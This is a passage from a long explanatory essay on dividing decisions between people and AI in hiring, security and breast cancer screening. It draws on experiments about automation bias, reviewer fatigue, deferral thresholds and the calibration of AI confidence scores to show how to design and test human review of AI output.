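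It also means the benefit could disappear if the AI became less accurate. If people kept following the advice on book reviews as readily as before, the advice would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell from 84% to about 63%. Something similar could happen to a security team that tests a camera system at one site and installs it at another where it makes more errors.

The comparison does not prove that conversation caused the difference in results, since the two experiments also used different tasks, people and AI systems. Some jobs also leave no time for conversation. A recruiter can ask the software which line of a CV supports its claim about an applicant, but a security operator may have only seconds to judge an alert.

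Working well with AI also seems to be partly a separate skill. In the chat experiment, people's ability when working alone correlated only weakly (0.34) with their ability when working with AI. An employer therefore cannot assume that its best recruiters will also be the best at reviewing AI recommendations.

### What changes as AI improves

When an AI is more accurate, people benefit more from following it but have fewer of its errors to correct. The gain over the human alone therefore increases, while the gain over the AI alone can shrink. A vendor may be able to report the largest improvement in recruiters' accuracy in cases where the recruiters add little to the AI's judgement.

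Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. If the AI is 70% accurate, the reviewer corrects 150 errors and can wrongly overrule up to 150 of the 700 right answers, or 21%, before doing more harm than good. If the AI is 98% accurate, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and can wrongly overrule only 10 of the 980 right answers, or about 1%, a limit few people are careful enough to stay within.

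Face-matching experiments show how hard it is to combine human and AI judgement well. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, truthfully told 129 people that a system would judge 92.3% of face pairs correctly. Its help made them more accurate, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the system made no errors, but every participant fell short of a perfect score because people often overruled it.

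People can also stop correcting a strong AI. Campagner and colleagues found signs of this in seven sets of clinical data. They call it a "dominance trap", in which the AI's advantage discourages the corrections that synergy depends on. A reviewer of a very accurate system can therefore fail by overruling it too often or too rarely.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much room people had to correct an AI model's answers on tasks such as checking facts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of a group of people. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

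Combining human and AI judgements had more room to improve accuracy in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), partly because the researchers selected tasks on which AI still made many mistakes. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and the AI got 65.3%. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78%. None of the methods the researchers tried could do this reliably, and on average even the best rules for choosing did slightly worse than the better of the two sources.

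People were a less useful check on the AI when they could see its suggestions. Of the items the AI got wrong, they got 36.7% right without help and 20.6% right when they could see three possible answers from the AI. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop.

They also found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and those of a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. A person's opinion was therefore more independent than a second model's, at least when the person had not seen the AI's answer. This independence may remain a reason to involve people even when they are less accurate than the AI, but only if there is some way to tell which is right when they disagree.

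### Why an average does not settle a particular case

Results vary widely across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and more than 90% of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. So even though the average is -0.35, one workplace could see large synergy and another a large loss.

Many experiments also differ from hiring and security work in ways that could limit how well their results apply. Online participants, who benefited less from AI than other people in the 2026 analysis, have no training in the job and little at stake. A person in an experiment may see only what the AI sees, whereas an operator can check the access logs or send a guard to the door. On the other hand, participants do not have to judge hundreds of alerts over a night shift, which can tire an operator.

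*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a courtroom trial whose result differed from the usual one. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to require arrested people to deposit money before their release. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following it automatically would have tended to do worse than the judge, largely because more people would have had to deposit money unnecessarily. The risk score was a simple formula, but the researchers found that a language model would also have done worse than the judge.

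Average accuracy also counts every error equally. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, people judged whether an AI agent's plans were safe. With suggestions from an AI, they recognised 81.2% of the unsafe plans, down from 89.7% without them, but got better at recognising safe ones. A similar change might improve a security team's overall score while more intruders got through.

### Running the test on an organisation's own cases

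An organisation can learn more about its own situation by running a three-arm test on past cases. Suppose a security team wants to know whether operators should check a camera system's intruder alerts. It collects several hundred clips, leaving out any the vendor used to train the system. Some must be clips the system did not flag at the time, or the test cannot reveal the system's misses. Someone then works out what happened in each clip, using evidence that neither the operators nor the system will see, such as a guard's report or later footage.

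The team runs the system on every clip and assigns clips to operators at random, showing the system's output for some and hiding it for others. No operator should judge the same clip twice. Random assignment matters because people use AI selectively. Kaya and Bogers describe how recruiters at Jobindex decide for each job whether to consult the software's suggestions, partly based on how difficult the job seems. Comparing jobs where recruiters consulted the software with jobs where they did not could therefore confuse the effect of the software with the difficulty of the job.

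The operators should have the same time and tools as on a normal shift. If they can usually call up a second camera, a test that shows them a single clip will underestimate their accuracy. Here are some invented results for 500 clips, 100 of which show an intruder.

| | Intruders missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 400) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20 | 40 | 88% |
| System alone | 10 | 80 | 82% |
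| Both | 14 | 16 | 94% |

The combination shows synergy in overall accuracy, but it misses four more intruders than the system alone. The team has to decide whether avoiding 64 false alarms is worth missing those four. It should also recalculate the results for its own base rate, since far fewer than one in five clips of real footage show an intruder. Operators who expect intruders that often may also be more alert than on an ordinary night.

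The team can learn why the combination succeeds or fails by asking some operators to record an answer before they see the system's output and a final answer afterwards. The team can then count how often these operators corrected the system's errors and how often they overruled its correct answers. Committing to an answer first may change how people respond to the system's output, so other operators should work as usual.

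Small tests can give misleading results. With 100 cases in each arm, the margin of error for a difference like the one between 73% and 69% in the hotel reviews would be about 13 points either way. Reducing it to 4 points would take about 1,000 cases in each arm, though fewer may be enough if every arm uses the same cases. Several operators should take part, because one person's habits could otherwise determine the result.

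A live trial can show how people behave when their decisions count. In the design that Ben-Michael and colleagues used, a person makes every decision, and the AI's recommendation is shown or withheld at random. The AI never has to act alone, so the design works even where the law requires a human decision. The researchers can still calculate a range for how well the AI would have done by itself. The people affected by the decisions must not learn whether the decision-maker saw a recommendation, because knowing could change how they behave.

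*Better Together* (2025) applies a similar design to hiring. In one experiment, an AI interviewed all applicants, but only some recruiters, chosen at random, saw the resulting reports. The hiring managers who later interviewed the selected candidates did not see the reports or know what the experiment was about, so the AI's assessments could not directly influence their judgement.

### Why past decisions make a poor answer key

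If an employer tests software on old applications and counts an answer as correct when it matches the recruiters' original decision, the test measures agreement with those recruiters. If they rejected somebody who would have been excellent, the test penalizes software that recommends this person and rewards a recruiter who repeats the mistake. Software trained on the old decisions can then score well by copying the recruiters' errors.

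Later outcomes are a better guide, but the employer knows them only for the people it hired. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this the problem of selective labels. Security records have the same problem. If an operator dismissed an alert and nobody investigated, the log shows a false alarm whether or not there was an intruder.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) shows how poor past choices can be. It studied how a Fortune 500 company chose applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Among the people interviewed, the strength of recruiters' preference for an applicant had almost no relationship to whether the company hired them. Li and colleagues estimate that the company hired 10% of the applicants its recruiters selected, and would have hired 32% of those selected by a conventional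 algorithm and 27% of those selected by an algorithm designed to give chances to applicants for whom its predictions were less certain.

Many of the applicants the algorithms preferred had never been interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from the results of similar applicants who had. This works only if recruiters were not acting on something important that was missing from the data. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, which allowed the researchers to check. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no hidden insight. However, getting hired is itself a decision by the company, and the researchers had performance ratings for only a small group of employees, though those ratings supported the same conclusion.

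An employer can rely less on such inferences by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. This takes some interview time, but it shows how many capable people the recruiters and the software are missing. A security team can have someone review a random sample of unflagged footage, or have a colleague climb the fence to test whether anyone notices.

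## Choosing which steps and cases a person should handle

The experiments give some reason to divide a task between people and AI, but they do not show which parts each should do. An organisation can first decide which steps of its process to automate, which to leave to a person and which to divide between the two. It can then decide which cases within each divided step should go to a person and which to AI.

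### Five questions about each step

1. How bad is an error?
2. Can it be undone?
3. Will anyone find out?
4. Does a person have information the AI lacks?
5. Is there time to look?

The estimate of harm should include harm to applicants and passers-by, which may never appear in the organisation's own accounts. It should also cover false alarms and misses separately, because one can be far worse than the other.

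An employer can correct a wrong interview time with a phone call, but can reverse a wrongful rejection only until it fills the job. Making an error reversible sometimes takes less work than reviewing every case. For example, an employer could hold rejections for a week before sending them, and a security system could lock a door instead of calling the police.

People correct the errors they find out about, and can learn from them. An applicant booked for two interviews at the same time will complain, but one wrongly rejected by a filter will probably never know. Giving the decision to a recruiter does not solve this, because the recruiter will not hear about wrongful rejections either. Where errors stay hidden, the organisation needs to check decisions at random, whether a person or software made them.

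A person's knowledge matters most when the AI lacks it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook how much their information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is severe, using the AI alone is best as soon as it is more accurate than the person, but if the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be more accurate by some margin before using it alone is best. A recruiter who only rereads the CV that the software has scored is therefore unlikely to add much.

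Sometimes there is no time for review. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) points out that when a person and an AI cannot confer before each action, the AI has to act as a delegate and make choices that nobody reviews. The organisation can still limit which actions the AI may take.

The table applies the questions to five steps. The last column is a starting point, which a legal duty to involve a person may override.

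| Step | Harm from an error | Can it be undone? | Will anyone find out? | Can a person add information? | Time to look? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an interview | Small | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Full automation |
| Stopping a gate that is closing on someone | Severe | No | Yes | No | No | Full automation |
| Screening out an applicant | Large for the applicant | Not for long | Rarely | Sometimes | Some | Selective automation, with random checks |
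| Passing over footage with no alert | Possibly severe | No | Often not | Sometimes | Only for a sample | Selective automation, with random checks |
| Stopping someone after a face match | Large | Only in part | Usually | Yes, by talking to them | Usually | Augmentation |

### When to send a case to a reviewer

Within a step, the simplest way to sort cases is to let the AI decline the ones it is likely to get wrong. Engineers call this the *reject option*, meaning that the system declines to answer, not that it turns down an applicant. Declining more cases reduces errors among the system's answers but leaves more cases for someone else to handle. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Chow's rule is to decline when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.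 If a review costs $5 and an error $500, the system should hand over any case with more than a 1% chance of error.

That calculation assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. *Learning to defer*, a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, also takes the person's errors into account. The system learns from past cases that record both the person's decision and the right answer, so it can hand over the cases in which the person is likely to do better. Suppose software often misjudges blurred faces, but officers looking at the same images do no better. The reject option would still send these cases to the officers, while a system that had learned to defer would not. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes in reviewers' performance, such as those that come with fatigue or experience.

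An organisation can apply the same idea without training a new system. It needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the AI is wrong about the case
- *q*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects
- *r*, the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer spoils
- *L*, the loss from an error
- *c*, the cost of a review

Without review, the expected loss is p·L. With review, the organisation pays c, still suffers the errors that the reviewer fails to correct, which cost p·(1 − q)·L on average, and suffers new errors where the reviewer overrules a right answer, which cost (1 − p)·r·L. Review therefore pays when

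p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·r·L

The left side is what the reviewer saves, and the right side is what the review costs, including the damage it does. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > (c/L + r) / (q + r)

Suppose an error costs $500, a review costs $5, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors but makes 2% of its right answers wrong. Review then pays for itself if the AI has more than about a 4.8% chance of being wrong. At a 10% chance, a review saves an average of $30 by correcting errors and costs $14, including $9 from new errors. If the reviewer corrects only 10% of the AI's errors, the threshold rises to 25%. Even free reviews would lower it only to about 17%.

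All five questions about steps correspond to parts of this rule. Severity and reversibility determine L, and a person with extra information will have a higher q. If nobody finds out about errors, the organisation cannot estimate p, q or r. Time affects c and q, because a rushed reviewer spends less time on each case but catches fewer errors.

The rule's most important assumption is that both kinds of error cost the same, which is seldom true in hiring or security. Suppose a missed intruder costs $5,000 and a false alarm $500, with the same reviewer. When the software clears a clip, the reviewer may catch a miss or create a false alarm, and review pays if the chance of an intruder is above 0.5%. When the software raises an alert, the reviewer may prevent a false alarm or dismiss a real intruder, and review pays only if the chance that the alert is false is above 26%. Reviewing only the alerts,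 as is usual, can still make sense, because most alerts may be false and intruders are rare in cleared footage. But a team whose alerts are nearly always right could do harm by letting operators dismiss them.

The rule also assumes that q and r are the same for easy and hard cases, and that reviewing one case does not affect the next. If reviewers don't have time for every case that passes the threshold, they should start with those where each minute of review saves the most. The rule does not account for any right to a human decision or an appeal, which an applicant may have even when their case does not pass the threshold.

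*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining a person's and an AI's stated probabilities, such as following whichever is more confident, does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This is true even if the probabilities are accurate. An organisation therefore needs to measure q and r on its own cases, which requires planting errors and keeping careful records.

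### An experiment with selective automation

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of sorting on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o, could not. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. When that estimate was 50%, they were right about 62% of the time, so their judgement clearly helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have done by following it.

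The researchers used these results to design a policy in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. They then tested the policy on new participants.

| Design | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person decides every case without AI | 68.9% |
| Person decides every case and sees the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI settles confident cases, person decides the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
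| AI settles confident cases, person decides the rest and sees its estimate | 74.9% |

Selective automation did better than having either the person or the AI decide everything. It also reduced the average human time per statement to 20 seconds, from about 45 when people decided every case with the AI's estimate. Showing people the estimate on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, so an organisation that wants independent human opinions on those cases may lose little by hiding it.

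The gain was small, and better AI would make it smaller. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-4o the best policy sends 45.5% of statements to people and beats full automation by 2.3 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, and web access, it would send 13.9% to people and gain 0.4 points. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol assume that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were members of the public with no inside knowledge of the statements, unlike a recruiter who knows the team or a guard who can check the scene in person.

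### Whether the AI's confidence can be trusted

The deferral rule needs a value of p for each case, and the obvious source is the AI's own confidence score. A system is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration differs from ranking, which only requires that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

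A model's estimates of its own success can be far too high and still help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving 87 open problems in geometry. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The model itself had picked the problems, choosing ones it rated at 50% or better, so the study does not show how it would rate harder ones.

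Overconfidence is milder on ordinary questions but still common. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They reported 34% confidence that their guess was within a year of the correct age, but the true chance was about 10%. Predicting how well an applicant will do in a job is also hard, so a language model's high confidence in such a prediction deserves particular suspicion.

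A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of 15 models scored worse on calibration than they would have by picking one of four answers at random and always reporting 25% confidence. The best models did about as well as the one human tester. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a late-2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers to factual questions, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. The underlying test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalises wrong guesses, and models are meant to decline when they do not know enough.

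*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, shows how much this matters for dividing work. On the version of the test without buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in these answers was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. That confidence implies a 1.5% chance of error, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the deferral rule would release a typical answer without review. The actual error rate was 17%, high enough to justify reviewing all 123.

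Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence scores more widely. It assigned at least 90% confidence to 97 answers, five of which were wrong. Eight of the 26 answers with lower confidence were wrong, so a reviewer who checked only those 26 would have seen 8 of the 13 errors.

An organisation that knows the right answers to a sample of past cases can *recalibrate* the scores. If the AI was right in 80% of the cases where it reported 95% confidence, the organisation treats 95% as 80%. This also works for camera and face-matching software, whose scores often measure similarity rather than probability. The organisation has to recalibrate again when the cases change, for example at a new site with a different base rate. Recalibration does not make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If an AI gives nearly every answer the same score, the organisation learns how often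 the AI is wrong but not which answers to check.

Changing how a model is asked for its confidence may also help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models and found that they gave the same answer higher confidence when it was presented as their own than as a user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's made the scores better calibrated without retraining.

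In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an organisation first decides what error rate it will accept among the answers that the AI releases without review. Experts then check a sample, and the organisation uses the results to automate as much as it can within that limit. Experts are still needed because confirming a low error rate takes many checks. If they check 300 randomly chosen released answers and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

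### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial tested using AI scores to help decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this approach or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists normally read each one.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and reports interim results for the first 80,000 women. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images without the marks first. A radiologist always made the decision to recall a woman for further tests.

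| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group (46,345 compared with 83,231). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Despite the fewer readings, screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

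The trial tested the whole procedure, so its results don't distinguish the effect of assigning a second reader from that of the scores and marks. It took place at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one AI system, and had no AI-only group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI alone with the first human reader, using past examinations of about 116,000 women. The AI found more cancers (9.33 per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the reader) but would have recalled more women (6.5%, against 5.5%).

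The deferral rule should specify whether anyone reads the lowest-risk images. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 they read. At the 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of work per cancer. Automating this group would have saved roughly two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. The radiologists also had information that the images lacked. They recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

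The researchers could measure misses because cancer is usually found eventually. Tissue samples confirmed which of the recalled women had cancer. If a radiologist wrongly cleared a woman, doctors would often diagnose her cancer within two years, and the researchers counted it as a miss for the procedure used to screen her. No registry records how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and an intruder who takes nothing may leave no trace. An employer or security team could use an AI score to set the number of reviewers, as the Swedish trial did, but they would need random checks to find their misses.

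## Why reviewers miss AI errors, and how to design and test their review

Several problems make reviewers miss an AI's errors or overrule its right answers, and they need different remedies. A break will help an operator who has watched screens for too long, but not a recruiter who trusts the software too much.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The reviewer could find the error, sometimes easily, but relies on the output instead of checking. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early examples from flight simulators, where faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and from radiology, where it led doctors to miss cancers. Automation bias may also have affected the participants who followed a racially biased hiring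 AI about 90% of the time.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a plainly wrong grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one exercise and a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, so finding the right grade took only simple arithmetic. The right grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an algorithm had.

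When the grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the right grade on average. Attributing it to an algorithm increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too high, the supposed source made no detectable difference. If recruiters behave the same way, they will be especially poor at correcting scores that are too low, which are the ones that lose applicants a job. The teachers were only answering a survey, though, and even when they thought a colleague had given the low grade, they left nearly half of the original 3-point error in place on average.

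### Less effort as the AI improves

Automation bias can affect reviewers who are trying hard, but a reviewer may also reasonably decide that the effort is not worth it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this choice for a recruiter, who can either follow the AI or make an effort and find the right answer for certain. If avoiding that effort is worth a tenth as much as a right decision, the recruiter makes the effort only when the AI's signal puts the chance that an applicant is good between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI leaves that much doubt less often, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants and more of the AI's remaining errors can get through. In this model, decisions can get worse as the AI improves, until it is so accurate that checking no longer matters.

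In a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and was paid an hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics. The recruiters had to pick the applicants above a set level of mathematical ability, so every decision was either right or wrong. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the other 32. The results below come from those 32, adjust for differences between recruiters, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

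| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

In the experiment, recruiters with good AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, and took about as long. Yet the experiment is well known for showing that good AI makes recruiters careless, and a popular book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration* says that recruiters with good AI made worse decisions than those with none. The group with the 75% AI stood out by spending half as long again on each application. Its one-point lead in correct decisions over the group with the 85% AI could easily be chance. The lead was clearer, though still borderline, on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident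 right answers.

Collins also notes that the two groups' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates its AI had selected, and the other only that it was "pleased", so the wording may have affected how closely each group checked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more confident about the difference in time. He sees a bigger problem in the recruiters overruling the 85% AI, which made them about 11 points less accurate than if they had followed it.

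Agarwal and colleagues have since found a weaker version of the effect in their fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when the AI gave a confident estimate, but this harmed their own judgement little, and showing them the full estimate was still the best policy for the cases they decided. Employers therefore have little reason to buy worse software to keep recruiters attentive.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the pay needed to keep reviewers alert rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each error the reviewer catches. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $10 if the AI is wrong in one case in 10, and at least $1,000 if it is wrong in one case in 1,000.

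### Long watches, rare targets and time pressure

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to do this monitoring, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarm fails.

The limit may be shorter when people are busy. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for prohibited items. When their workload was high, their detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes, then faster as the shift went on. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance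 changes over a session.

Rare targets are hard to find, even when the person looking is fresh. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when targets were rare (for example, in 2% of images rather than 50%). When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided more quickly that no target was present. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target. Someone who reviews a good AI has a similar task, because the errors they are looking for are rare.

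Time pressure makes all of this worse because checking an answer takes minutes, while approving it takes one click. Hua, Hancock and Carragher found that people matching faces relied more on an automated system when they were short of time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes having a person approve each decision as the strongest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows.

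### Loss of skill

A reviewer also has to know how to do the work. Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, observed that people lose skills they do not use. Automation takes away their routine practice, but they still have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. The supervisors of her day had learned by running the plant by hand, and she reported concern that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

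Bainbridge also described operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A security operator who sees only alerts doesn't know what happened before them. A colleague who has watched the car park all evening may know that the man by the gate has been waiting for a lift since nine.

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters who used generative AI and found signs of lost skills, particularly among junior staff. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI shaped the information they based their decisions on by helping to define jobs, write interview scoring guides and summarise what candidates said. A recruiter who has never written job requirements without AI may struggle to tell when it has written the wrong ones. The interviews could not measure how much worse the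 recruiters' decisions had become.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also overrule the AI when it is right. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI was correct more than 99% of the time, and they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. In-Mind suggests that people who are responsible for a decision reject correct AI advice because they want to contribute something, underestimate how accurate the AI is, and trust advice from humans more.

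Reviewers also miss errors because they are overconfident. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but relied too much on what they had found themselves. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, as though the two could not share a mistake. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did.

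Measures meant to stop people trusting AI too much can therefore make them trust it too little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The warning may have been useful, but a recruiter who knows the software makes mistakes still has to work out which answers are wrong.

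### Designing the review

According to the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), human oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An organisation can improve all three, though some of the usual methods have much better evidence than others.

Reviewers can counter automation bias by making their own judgement before they see the AI's. According to the online publication Every, researchers who compared ways to reduce over-reliance in 2021 found that designs like this worked best, but users liked them least. A recruiter might rate an applicant against each requirement and save the ratings before seeing the software's score. This takes more time, and it might make overconfident people more attached to their own opinion.

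Another option is to show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict, such as the parts of a CV relevant to each requirement, with no score. But clearer evidence does not always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check the work of AI agents. People given a long log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

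The radiology study suggests that reviewers benefit more from information the AI never had. They also need the original material, because a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of an interview cannot see what the summary left out.

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each independently catches 40% of the AI's errors, and either can overrule the AI, together they catch 64%. But if each also wrongly overrules 5% of the AI's right answers, together they wrongly overrule almost 10%. Requiring both to agree before overruling the AI reduces that to 0.25%, but they then catch only 16% of its errors. The 64% is optimistic, because two people who have seen the same AI score are likely to miss some of the same errors. The second reviewer should at least not know what the first decided.

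Caseload limits should cover both session length and time per case. At the airport studied in Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, screeners moved between four jobs about every 20 minutes. An employer can set the time per case by timing careful reviews. If reading an application properly takes three minutes, a recruiter can review 20 an hour, and a target of 60 means most will not be read properly.

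Selective automation reduces the caseload and can make errors more common among the cases that people still review. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 15 of those errors are among the 100 cases about which it is least confident. Someone who reviews all 1,000 will find an error in one of every 50 cases, while someone who reviews only those 100 will find one in about every seven. Nobody will catch the other five errors without also checking a sample of the other 900 cases.

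Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the AI without being penalised for it. Many of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed felt compelled to use AI by their managers or by the need to work faster. A manager can discourage overrides without meaning to, for example by requiring a written explanation only when the recruiter disagrees with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements.

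Making clear that the reviewer is responsible for the result also helps. In the grading experiment, teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility explained more than half of their extra deference to its harsh grades. None of this evidence shows how many more errors reviewers catch when they can override freely.

Feedback on outcomes may teach reviewers when to trust the AI, but some jobs provide hardly any unless the organisation creates it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that airport screeners see real threats too rarely to learn from them how well they are doing. Practice without the AI can help too. Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is not possible. Recruiters could screen a few applications each week without software,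 which would also show the employer how accurate they are unaided.

### Measuring whether the review works

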